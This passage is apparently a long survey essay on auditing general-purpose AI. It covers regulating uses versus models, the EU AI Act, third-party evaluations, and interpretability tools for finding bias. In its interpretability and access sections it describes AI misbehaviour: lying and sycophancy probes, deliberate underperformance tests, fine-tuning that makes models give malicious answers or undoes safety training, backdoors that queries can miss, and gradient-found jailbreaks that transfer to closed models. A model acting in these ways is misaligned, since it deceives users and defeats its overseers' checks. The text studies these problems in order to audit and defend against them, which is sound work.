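Wang and colleagues argue that regulators should generally target the uses and effects of AI, and only rarely the models. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The uses of a general-purpose model have little in common. Hiring and credit software raise similar worries about fairness, but a children's story may be unsuitable for its readers, and a legal draft may contain invented facts or reveal a client's secrets.
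2. Fine-tuning and instructions change how the model performs even one of these tasks, often unpredictably.
3. Whether the output harms anyone also depends on the users, the purpose and the organisation's procedures.
4. Harm therefore comes from the model and its context together.
5. A test of the model alone leaves out that context, so it cannot adequately reveal concrete harms.
6. The features that all uses share are mainly technical, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it, and these are poor guides to harm.
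7. Rules should therefore target uses and consequences.

The evidence for the first three steps is good. For example, Claude Sonnet 5's replies to an injured user differed between the consumer app and the API. But the fifth step is too strong, because context may contribute to every harm without making every harm vary much from one use to another. A model auditor can also supply some context, for instance by testing the model with instructions typical of twenty kinds of product. The fourth step implies only that a pass gives limited reassurance, and every firm that uses the model can still take a failure as a warning.

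The sixth step is a strong objection to rules that depend on computing power. Such a rule may miss a program that spreads misinformation with little computing power and cover a harmless climate model that uses a lot. Companies can also design their models to avoid the rule. Wang and colleagues compare this with European rules on genetically modified crops, which covered one laboratory technique. Seed producers turned instead to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations, and the resulting crops may be at least as risky. But this objection applies to using technical features to decide which models a rule covers. A regulator could still require model tests and decide whom to cover by some other feature, such as the number of users.

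Wang and colleagues make an exception for rules aimed at the technology if rules about its use would be impractical, if the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and if the benefits outweigh the costs. Rules against AI help with biological weapons may qualify, because punishing people after an attack would be too late. They also suggest that regulators could require image generators to block fake intimate images of real people.

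For biological weapons, the model can be treated as one link in a *risk chain*. An attacker who gets help from the model still has to obtain materials and equipment, grow the organism, test it and release it. A model test might show that a chatbot can explain one of these steps, but it can't show that a user could carry out the whole plan. Governments can intervene elsewhere in the chain, for example by screening orders for biological materials.

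These exceptions are hard to reconcile with one of their examples. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm. Wang and colleagues criticise the bill for ignoring how people would use the model, yet catastrophic harm is the main case in which they accept rules for models. They could reasonably argue that such an assessment needs to consider the whole risk chain, but that would justify improving the assessment rather than dropping it.

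### What a developer is better placed to test

The first reason to test the model itself is that an integrator usually can't retrain it or find out what was in its training data. Wang and colleagues themselves say that developers should not be exempt from responsibility, because they control the core components and a few of them supply nearly everyone else. Mökander and colleagues describe an example from before general-purpose models became common. Researchers found that commercial programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph were less accurate for darker-skinned women, and after they published this, all the companies quickly improved their programs. Customers could not have fixed the fault at its source, even if they had discovered it.

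A developer can also run far more tests than an integrator. Suppose a fault affects one request in 1,000, whatever instructions the integrator adds. An integrator with 100 test cases has about a 10% chance of seeing it, while a developer with 10,000 is almost certain to. A thousand small integrators running 100 tests each would still learn little individually unless they shared their results. But if a fault depends on an integrator's own instructions, the developer may never try the instructions that cause it.

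Some severe risks are also present in many uses. A model that can help with a biological weapon could offer that help through a homework tutor as well as a general chatbot, unless the tutor's maker has blocked such requests. If the model's developer tests for this ability, tutoring companies don't each have to repeat the test, and they probably don't have the biologists to run it.

Model tests may also help courts decide who is responsible for an injury. Under American product law, the supplier of a component is generally liable only if the component was defective, if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it, or if the integration made it defective. Wang and colleagues explain that this rule is hard to apply to AI because an integrator's changes can alter the model itself, after which nobody can neatly separate the model from the product. A record of the model's behavior before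 those changes would at least give a court something to compare the product with.

### Who should test and disclose what

*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to divide the work of making general-purpose models fair. It defines providers as anyone who makes a model available for general use, including websites that host other people's models, and deployers as firms that build a model into an application for customers or their own staff.

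Raman and colleagues want each party to gather and disclose the information it is best placed to obtain. They do not ask either party to achieve a fixed result, such as selecting one group at no less than 80% of another's rate, because they agree that fairness depends on context and doubt that providers can simply remove bias from a model. For example, historians and lawyers search old property deeds for clauses that barred people of certain races from owning a home, and a model that avoids all racist language might be useless for this work.

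Providers should study how their training decisions affect bias, including whether a bias survives fine-tuning. They should also disclose which firms use their models and in which fields. A provider that cannot afford the research should release enough information for outsiders to do it.

Deployers should disclose what their product is for, whether they have modified the model, what the product stores about its users and how it adapts to them. They should also record which social groups their users belong to, though they could restrict this information to auditors and public agencies because publishing it may put some users at risk. They should test the product before and after release, with real and artificial data, using both their own staff and outsiders.

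No single test covers all of this. A benchmark typically uses artificial data before release, while incident reports come from real use. Incident reports miss harms that people do not notice. For example, a rejected applicant seldom learns how the software scored other candidates. Raman and colleagues suggest combining incident reports with audits of past decisions, which can reveal a pattern that no individual would see.

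Under this proposal, a deployer's duties would increase with its resources and the possible harm. A regulator would consider how severe the harm is, how many people it could affect, which groups would bear it and whether they could avoid the system. Small firms would therefore usually have lighter duties, but even a simple program that helps allocate organs for transplant could need close scrutiny.

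Disclosing who uses which model would be particularly useful for finding shared errors, since auditors would know which products to test on the same cases. It is less practical for models that anyone can download, because the provider may not know who uses them. Raman and colleagues also admit that transparency does not guarantee that anyone will act. Their proposal would make many faults easier to find and trace, but someone else would have to require that they be fixed.

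### A failure between the components

Even with this division of duties, a failure can arise when parts that different firms control interact. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) proposes auditing the *cascade*, the process by which components affect each other along the chain from model to user. One component may retrieve documents, another filter the output, and a third add the user's preferences. Each firm usually sees only the parts it manages.

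Their main example is an imaginary chatbot that a company offers its staff for mental health support. An employee writes that she feels overwhelmed. A database adds her recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies all this as a mental health crisis. The company's server then sends a crisis plan to a language model, which writes a therapeutic reply. The company also files a formal report about her, although she was under ordinary stress.

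Whether an audit would catch this depends on what the auditor examines.

| What the auditor examines | Test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Reviews how it built and tested the model | No problem, since it did not design the chatbot |
| The language model | Gives it crisis plans and checks the replies | No problem, since the replies fit the plans |
| The crisis-detection service | Gives it single messages with known answers | Probably no problem, since the messages have no work history attached |
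| The chatbot, with a new account | Types the employee's message | Probably no problem, since the database has nothing to add |
| The chatbot, with a realistic account | Types the same message | Finds the report but may not find the cause |
| The cascade | Records what each component receives and sends, then changes one at a time | Finds the report and traces it to the added messages |

Suppose the service wrongly detects a crisis in 1% of ordinary messages when it processes them alone, but in 10% when the database adds messages about deadlines. If staff send 10,000 ordinary messages a month, false reports rise from 100 to 1,000. The database retrieved the right messages and the language model followed its plan, so testing each component separately would not reveal the fault.

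The company could fix this by retrieving fewer messages, switching to another detection service or having a person check each case before filing a report. The last fix needs no technical change, and auditors would be most likely to suggest it if they asked who had decided to let software open a case on its own. That is a governance question, and Mökander and colleagues do not propose governance audits for companies of this kind.

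Real cascades may be much harder to trace. Neumann and Singh compare them to soup, because an inspector who dislikes the taste cannot easily remove one ingredient. Components may send results back to each other or run only under certain conditions, and an AI agent may choose different tools for each request. Open model weights do not solve this, because the software around the model may still be hidden.

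The number of combinations also grows quickly. Ten components with two settings each have 1,024 possible configurations. Software testers often test only enough configurations to include every pair of settings at least once, which takes six for ten such components. But the chatbot's false reports occur only when the added messages, the detection service and automatic reporting are combined, so a set chosen to cover pairs could miss them.

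Neumann and Singh suggest research on tracking data between components, but they don't offer a tested procedure or measure how often cascades cause harm. In the ARC-AGI-3 results, the adapted set-up raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 36 points at maximum effort, which is evidence that the software around a model can greatly affect its performance. A full cascade audit would need several companies to cooperate, but the integrator could start by logging what passes between the components it connects, even if it can't see inside them.

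### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules for models as well as for uses. Under Article 53, providers of general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested a model. They must also give developers who build the model into their own systems the information needed to use it, publish a summary of the training content and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

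Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk". They must evaluate the models, including by attacking them as an adversary would, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and tampering. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the kind of technical proxy that Wang and colleagues criticise. The European Commission can also add models on other grounds.

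Signatories to a voluntary code of practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk. They are exempt if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or safer, or if they searched early and could not find a suitable evaluator.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

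The European Commission is still working out who counts as a qualified independent evaluator. Its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, describes a proposal that the Commission's AI Office presented to experts from 19 organisations in July. The office wants to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators should know the relevant field, have the skills to assess systemic risks, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. These are the office's current views, which may change.

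The Act has separate duties for high-risk uses, which include recruitment. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Once they apply, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, can take on a provider's duties. For now, the EU is further along in applying its rules on general-purpose models than its rules on how employers use those models.

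New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent audits of AI that companies use to inform employment decisions, so it covers the application rather than the underlying model. Raman and colleagues criticise its exemption for tools with human oversight, because studies show that such oversight often fails to prevent bias. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, focuses on the largest developers. It requires them to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and report how much outside evaluators were involved, but as passed it did not require independent audits.

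### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

Developers generally present outside evaluation as a way to check and supplement their own work. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, it can help confirm safety claims and add independent methods and expertise. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes it as additional evidence about a model's capabilities and safeguards. A company that uses outside evaluation for these purposes does not by itself take on an obligation to fix the problems an evaluator finds.

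The best evidence on what happens next comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and colleagues published in November 2026. They collected 449 reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026. They classified 211 of the 1,120 findings in these reports as adverse, meaning that they might indicate a credible safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks, and 179 of those met their criteria for significant risk.

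They found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179 (86%). A response counted only if the company described a measure, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction, and said explicitly that the finding had led to it. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of significant findings counted as having no response. A developer that retrained its model without crediting the evaluator would be counted this way, and some may prefer to fix a fault quietly, especially if attackers could exploit it. But outsiders can't distinguish a quiet repair from no repair, so an integrator that reads about a fault in the model it uses doesn't know whether the current version still has it.

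Publicity can work, as it did with the programs that misjudged darker-skinned women, but people tend to remember such cases because they ended well. The Belfer Center study, which also looked at oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, recommends formal procedures for responding to findings, repairing faults and verifying the repairs. Under such a system, auditors who found that a model marked down older applicants would send their test cases to the developer, who would have to reply by a fixed date. The auditors would then repeat the cases on the repaired model, and integrators would repeat them on their own products.

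## From explaining single answers to finding mechanisms shared across tasks

After a developer repairs a model that marked down older applicants, auditors can rerun their test cases to see whether the scores are now fair. But the results don't show whether the same fault affects loan decisions or the way the model writes about grandparents. That depends on the cause, which interpretability methods try to find. An auditor with many uses to cover gains the most from finding causes that operate in several of them.

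### What, why and how

In their 2021 report, Bommasani and colleagues distinguished three levels of understanding a model. The first is *what* it does, which anyone can study from its behaviour. The second is *why* it gave an answer, meaning which parts of the input or training data were responsible. The deepest is *how* it computes the answer, meaning which internal representations and mechanisms it uses. For example, GPT-3 usually added small numbers correctly. The numbers in the prompt, or similar sums in the training data, might explain why it gave a particular answer. But researchers would have to study its internal computation to tell whether it was really adding or using a shortcut that happens to work for small numbers.

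Behavioural tests suit an auditor who can only send inputs and see outputs, but each new use may need its own tests. An explanation of why a model gave an answer helps with a complaint about a single decision. Understanding the model's internal mechanisms could save the most effort, since what an auditor learns about a mechanism applies wherever the model uses it. Bommasani and colleagues imagined finding a mechanism that estimates race from a name. They argued that evidence of a model using one could justify banning the model from tasks such as loan decisions and predictive policing.

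### Explaining one rejection

*Input attribution* scores how much each part of an input affected one output. The simplest version removes a word and measures how the output changes. A more refined one, integrated gradients, compares the input *x* with a neutral baseline *x*′, such as a blank résumé. The score for part *i* is

*a*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × (average of ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ along the straight line from *x*′ to *x*)

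where *f* is the model's output. The scores add up to the difference between the two outputs. If a blank résumé gets 60 points and an applicant's gets 40, the method might assign −15 to a career gap, −4 to a missing certificate and −1 to her name.

This works well for a classifier that reads the same fields every time, because an engineer can average the scores over thousands of applications and learn which fields usually matter. Even so, the explanation comes from a separate calculation that may misdescribe the model. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a bad explanation can make people trust a bad model.

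An attribution describes one input and one output. An auditor who applies it to another input assumes that the same mechanism will produce the new output. This assumption is much riskier with a general-purpose model, because nobody knows whether the same mechanism operates across its many uses.

Job screening shows how the assumption can fail. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models résumés that differed only in signals of race or sex and told them not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, Mistral Small 24B's interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by about 2 percentage points. When the prompt also described a real company, the gap grew to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. An attribution made with the simple prompt would probably have given the candidate's name little weight, which could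 be badly wrong for the realistic prompt even if it was correct for the simple one.

A bedtime story has even less in common with résumé screening. If someone asks for a story about a child who becomes a carpenter and the model writes about a boy, attribution will probably point to the word "carpenter". It can't show whether the same association lowers the scores of women who apply for carpentry jobs, because the story request has no applicant's name to compare with the résumé, and any mechanism the two uses might share is inside the model.

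Asking a model to explain itself is no substitute for studying its mechanisms, because the explanation can omit factors that affected the decision. Karvonen and Marks examined Claude 4 Sonnet's written reasoning for 63 résumés where changing the demographic signal had reversed its decision. The reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

### Probes

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the layer's *activations*, written here as a vector *h*. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors, so that moving *h* along that direction makes the concept stronger or weaker.

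A *probe* is a small classifier that reads activations. It takes in activations from labelled examples, such as true and false statements, and returns a direction *w* and a probability:

P(false) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*·*h* + *b*)))

A researcher can check whether the direction works in another task by applying the probe there without retraining it. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

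*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports such tests on Llama-3.3-70B. Every probe scored above 0.95 on the kind of data used to train it. Probes trained on any of five kinds of true and false statements also worked on the other four. But a probe trained on what the paper calls "expectation-inverted lying" scored about 0.28 on those five kinds, which means it usually ranked false statements as more truthful than true ones.

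A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them, so the model had a common direction for truth that training on one domain had missed. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found a likely reason. The directions their probes relied on most seemed to encode surface features of the training examples. Restricting the probes to a small set of more abstract directions, which a language model chose from descriptions, closed 78% of the gap to a probe trained on the new data in an insider-trading test, but only 25% in a test of deliberate underperformance.

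Perfect transfer can mislead too. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on lies about one of three subjects detected lies about the other two with an AUROC of 1.000 in all six combinations. But all the lies used the same template, so the probes may have detected that instead. A stricter check would change the format as well as the subject. Even then, a probe only shows that information is present in the activations, and the model may not use it.

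### Steering a decision from inside

*Steering* tests whether the model uses the information. A researcher collects activations from two contrasting sets of texts, such as ones about men and ones about women, and takes the difference between the average activations as a vector *v*. The researcher then adds a multiple of *v* to the model's activations *h* on another task, *h*′ = *h* + *λv*, and checks whether its behaviour changes. The result is a curve of behaviour against the strength *λ*.

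Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, turned this into an audit in six steps:

1. Describe how people will use the model.
2. State what its decisions should and should not depend on.
3. Write test cases for that use.
4. Extract a vector for the concept, such as gender.
5. Remove explicit mentions of the concept from the cases, move the activations to a neutral point, and steer in both directions.
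6. Fit a line to the outputs and compare its slope, the model's sensitivity, with an agreed limit.

They applied the method to simulated trials, credit scoring, university admissions and medical questions. The gender vector came from sentences containing gender stereotypes, not from any of these tasks. For credit scoring, the table compares steering with two behavioural tests on 1,000 applicant profiles. Negative figures mean that the model rated women as bad risks less often than it did men.

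| Model | Sex stated in the profile | Names given almost only to one sex | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | +1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 |

An auditor who only changed the stated sex would have found almost no bias in Llama. Strongly gendered names revealed a bias in the direction that steering had indicated, which is good evidence that the internal test had detected a real bias. The sizes of the effects are less comparable, because the behavioural figures are gaps between two groups, while the steering figure is the change from neutral to one end of the scale.

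Steering also had little effect on the rest of the decision. Cyberey and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the outputs came from other facts, such as credit history. Steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, compared with up to 0.07 when they added names.

The results for trials are harder to interpret. Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, convicted speakers of African American dialect less than 3 percentage points more often than speakers of mainstream English. Steering towards the Black racial concept gave a sensitivity of almost 20. But a second race vector, from different texts and a different layer, gave 4.6, and stating the defendant's race reduced convictions of Black defendants by 14.7 points relative to White defendants. Reporting "a 20-point racial bias" would therefore be misleading, although the model's decisions clearly depend on race in some way.

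Most models showed little sensitivity on the medical questions. They may represent gender similarly in both tasks but use it in only one. If so, an auditor could extract the gender vector once but would still have to measure its effect in each use.

### When a direction stops working

Researchers can also steer to remove a bias. Karvonen and Marks took race and gender directions from simple synthetic scenarios and applied them to real résumés with realistic hiring prompts. For a direction *u* of length 1, they changed each activation to

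*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*u* − *b*)*u*

This sets the activation's position along *u* to *b*, the midpoint between the two groups. In the four open models tested, the gaps in interview rates usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5. The models' scores on a general knowledge test dropped by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

The same edit reduced a bias based on college affiliation. With names removed, models had favoured members of an alumni group at Howard University or Morehouse College, both historically Black, over members of one at Georgetown or Emory. Attribution could have identified the college as an influence, but not what the models inferred from it. The edit used a race direction found in unrelated scenarios and removed most of the effect, so the models had probably treated the college as a sign of race.

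Nguyen and Tan (2025) had less success in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They searched Gemma 2B for a "race subspace", a set of directions that changed admissions decisions in the same way as changing the applicant's name. Then they replaced each applicant's values in that subspace with the average over all races. Their bias score runs from 0, when every race gets the same decision, to 50.

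| Where they applied the admissions subspace | Bias score before | Bias score after | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 7.28 | 2.67 | +4 points |
| Admissions, with the profile as a bulleted list | 9.50 | 3.11 | −37 points |
| Admissions, with race stated | 22.32 | 4.83 | +21 points |

Editing the subspace still worked when the decision changed from admissions to hiring, but not when the format changed from a paragraph to a list. The bias score fell for the list only because the edited model rejected almost everyone. When race was stated, averaging the entire layer reduced bias about as much as editing the subspace. In Llama 3.2 3B, editing the subspace did not meaningfully reduce bias in any new setting.

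The two studies differ too much to say which result is typical. Karvonen and Marks used larger models and edited single directions at every layer and token. Nguyen and Tan edited only the last token at one layer, but they edited a subspace of 500 of the 2,048 dimensions, which could easily contain much besides race. An auditor should test a direction across formats as well as tasks, and check that the model still accepts a reasonable number of people.

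### Feature dictionaries and the toxic persona

Probes and steering vectors require the researcher to choose a concept in advance. A *feature dictionary* can suggest concepts that nobody thought of. Researchers usually build one with a sparse autoencoder, a program that takes in activations from a large body of text and learns to rebuild each one from a few directions:

*h* ≈ *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

Here *d*ᵢ is the direction for feature *i*, and *f*ᵢ is the feature's activation, which is zero for most features at any moment. The method produces a list of features and the texts that activate each one most strongly. People or models then use these texts to label the features. To test whether a feature operates in several tasks, a researcher can check which tasks activate it and then steer the model with it on those tasks.

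*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* provides the best evidence so far that one internal feature can affect many uses. OpenAI's researchers studied why training on bad code or bad advice makes a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. They started with a dictionary of 2.1 million features for GPT-4o, selected the 1,000 whose activity rose most after harmful fine-tuning, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that controlled misbehaviour most strongly.

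The strongest, the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. It was more active in every misaligned model the researchers examined than in the aligned ones, whether the harmful training concerned code, health, law or car repair. They suggest that GPT-4o learned various characters during pre-training and that the harmful examples strengthened the bad ones.

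Later work supports this account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering the other way returned misaligned models almost to normal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports extracting persona directions before any harmful fine-tuning, which makes it less likely that the fine-tuning created them.

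But the shared cause has several parts. The toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but not state more false facts, while a sarcasm feature did increase the false facts. No single feature produced exactly the same pattern of misconduct as any fine-tuned model.

A persona feature could also give an auditor an earlier warning than behavioural tests. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, but the tests detected no misalignment until the data contained 25% bad health advice or 75% insecure code. However, OpenAI's researchers knew what misconduct they were looking for and could compare the model before and after brief, narrow training. An auditor who receives a finished model may have neither advantage.

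Readable labels are also easy to misuse. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a small language model write audit reports on 60 policy passages. In one condition, the internal evidence came from the wrong passage. In 39 of those 60 reports, the conclusions were largely correct, but reviewers found that the model had seriously misused the irrelevant evidence. The model cited 96% of the available feature labels in that condition, compared with 93% when they came from the right passage. A person might be more careful, but an auditor should still use steering to confirm that a feature affects the behaviour before citing its label.

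### Circuits

A *circuit* is a set of a model's parts that together produce a behaviour. The parts are often attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP blocks, which process the activations at each word. To find them, a researcher runs the model on two prompts that call for different answers, copies one part's activations from one run into the other, and measures how the answer changes. Repeating this for other parts gives a list of those that affect the answer. Without further checks, comparing the lists from two tasks is a poor way to look for shared mechanisms.

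*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In one, the model reads that Matthew and Robert were at school and that Robert gave a ring to somebody, and should continue with "Matthew". In the other, it reads a list of coloured objects and must name the colour of one. The circuits for the two tasks shared 25 of 32 attention heads, or 78%. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to behave in the colour task as they did in the names task, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%.

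In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether such overlap is unusual. They found circuits for six tasks in five models, disabled each circuit, and measured the damage to every task. When the circuits were made up of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, disabling a task's own circuit reduced its accuracy by only 0.7 points more than disabling another task's circuit did. Even circuits for addition and science questions overlapped. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 parts common to all six circuits were MLP blocks, which may do general work that any task needs. A model that uses these blocks for two tasks therefore need not solve them in the same way.

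When the circuits were made of individual neurons, disabling a task's own circuit did 29.4 points more damage than disabling another task's. But these circuits varied greatly between examples of the same task. On average, the neurons found in at least half the examples made up only about 4% of each example's circuit. A preliminary test with dictionary features gave similar results. The circuits also depended on the search method. Those that two methods found for the same task overlapped less (0.23, where 1 means identical) than those that one method found for two different tasks (0.56).

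The 78% overlap is therefore weak evidence by itself. The repair experiment is stronger evidence, because Merullo and colleagues used what they knew about one task to predict how to fix another. They also compared only attention heads, which leaves out the MLP blocks that account for much of the overlap Li and Subramani found.

The same attention head can do different jobs. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines heads whose output translates into words that describe the task. One head in Llama-3.1-8B produced words like "cities" when the task was to name a capital and words like "companies" when it was to name a manufacturer. For a given task, 73% of these heads were the same whether the prompt gave instructions or examples. When a prompt failed, it had often activated these heads too weakly, and strengthening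 the activation fixed some of the failures. Two wordings of a task can therefore give very different results through largely the same mechanism.

Two tasks can appear to share a mechanism or not, depending on whether researchers compare attention heads or the directions that probes learn. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports that lying and sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's mistake, share attention heads in several models, including Llama-3.3-70B. A head counted as shared if it was among the most important for both tasks, on different content, and patching gave further support. The paper also compares the overlap with chance, which would be one head on average for two random lists of 32 in a model with 1,024 heads. But in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes trained on sycophancy in the same 70B model failed on other kinds of falsehood. Both results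 can be true because the same head can write different directions in different tasks.

### Choosing a method for many uses

The evidence suggests that a model's mechanisms are only partly shared across its uses, so the best method depends on what the auditor is looking for. Broad concepts and characters, such as gender or the toxic persona, often have directions that work in several uses, so feature dictionaries and steering suit these best. The steps a model takes to do a particular job are harder to isolate and compare, so for these an auditor should usually rely on behavioural tests in each use. Attribution remains useful for an applicant who wants to know what counted against her.

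When auditors don't know whether two uses share a mechanism, it usually makes sense to test the direction they already have before searching for a new one. Suppose it takes ten days to find a direction and one day to test it in another use. For twenty uses, separate searches would take 200 days, while one search and nineteen successful tests would take 29. A failed test adds one day to the ten needed for a new search. Testing first therefore saves time on average if the direction transfers more than one time in ten.

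The test should include a random direction of the same strength, because any large disturbance can change a model's answers. It should also use the integrator's real prompts, since the race subspace in Gemma failed when the prompt layout changed. The auditor has to repeat the test when the developer retrains the model. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that sycophancy and other kinds of falsehood had more similar directions before post-training than after, so an update can separate mechanisms that an earlier audit found to be shared.

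## Testing from outside and inspecting from inside

Probes, steering and circuit searches all need a model's activations. The developer has these, but outside auditors can often only send prompts and read the replies. Deeper access costs money and puts trade secrets at risk, so auditors who ask for it should know what it would help them find. Several research groups have studied what it helps find by planting faults in models and giving auditors different tools to look for them.

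### What each kind of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four main kinds of access. The table applies each to the same example, a suspicion that a model marks down older applicants.

| Access | What the auditor gets | How to check for age bias |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Submit pairs of applications that differ only in graduation year |
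| Grey-box | Some internals, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Measure how far the year shifts the probability of "reject", even when the decision stays the same |
| White-box | All weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune | Steer the model along a direction for age and see whether its decisions change |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and internal test results | Find out whether the developer tested for age bias and what it found |

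Researchers disagree about where grey-box access ends and white-box access begins. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues count fine-tuning on the auditor's own examples as grey-box access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), while Casper and colleagues count it as white-box.

Black-box access also varies a great deal. Some auditors have only the public product. For others, the developer can provide a version without refusal training, switch off the filters around the model, or show the model's written reasoning. Testing without refusal training or filters shows what the model could do if those safeguards failed, and the written reasoning helps auditors tell whether the model refused a task or was unable to do it.

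Even a little grey-box access can save a lot of work. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving one particular harmful reply. When an auditor estimates a small probability *p* from *n* runs, the relative standard error is about 1/√(*np*), so reducing it to 10% takes a million runs. If the developer reveals word probabilities, the auditor can calculate the reply's probability in one pass by multiplying the probabilities of its words. Other wordings of the same harmful content would need their own calculations.

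Documents help auditors decide what to test. For example, if auditors learn from them that an unrepresentative group rated the model's answers during training, they know which social biases to check first. But documents are hard to use without help from the people who wrote them. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to staff.

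### The case against relying on queries

Casper and colleagues point out that a twenty-word message from a vocabulary of 10,000 words can take 10⁸⁰ forms, so auditors test the few they expect to matter. They can easily miss a backdoor, a fault that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

This premise applies less to task-specific systems, which take a fixed list of inputs. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), GPT-6 Astra looks for planted flaws in medical prediction models by sending them arrays of inputs and reading their numerical predictions. An auditor can change one measurement at a time and see how the prediction changes.

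The second premise is that queries can prove a fault exists but cannot rule one out without further assumptions, such as those behind the 3/*n* bound on failure rates.

Casper and colleagues then argue that access to a model's internals makes the search for faults more powerful. Auditors can use gradients, instead of guessing, to find which small change to an input would most increase the chance of failure. This works very well for images, because pixel values can be changed slightly, but gradient attacks on language models rely on approximations because words can't be. Even so, researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running gradient searches on open models and trying the results on the closed ones. This supports the argument, but it also means that auditors without a model's weights can get some of the same benefit.

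With white-box access, an auditor can also alter the activations directly to look for states in which the model misbehaves, although real inputs might never produce those states. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that safety training suppressed. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid the safety training.

Their last premise is that access to a model's internals supports better explanations. Suppose an auditor worries that a model flatters users by agreeing with their politics. Conversations with the model can only supply examples for or against this. If no classifier could predict from the activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't adapt to users' politics. The reasoning is sound, but an auditor is unlikely to get this result, since a capable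 model will almost certainly represent what a user has said about politics, whether or not it uses this in its answers.

Casper and colleagues conclude that audit reports should state what access the auditors had, which is hard to dispute. They also conclude that white-box and outside-the-box access allow substantially more scrutiny than black-box access alone. This is true in principle, because someone with the weights can still run every black-box test. But auditors have limited time, and a tool that produces misleading evidence can leave them worse off.

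*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access. Queries give concrete evidence about the audited system, whatever its design, and carry less risk than deeper access. The paper leaves open when auditors need deeper access, which is largely an empirical question.

### Two contests with human auditors

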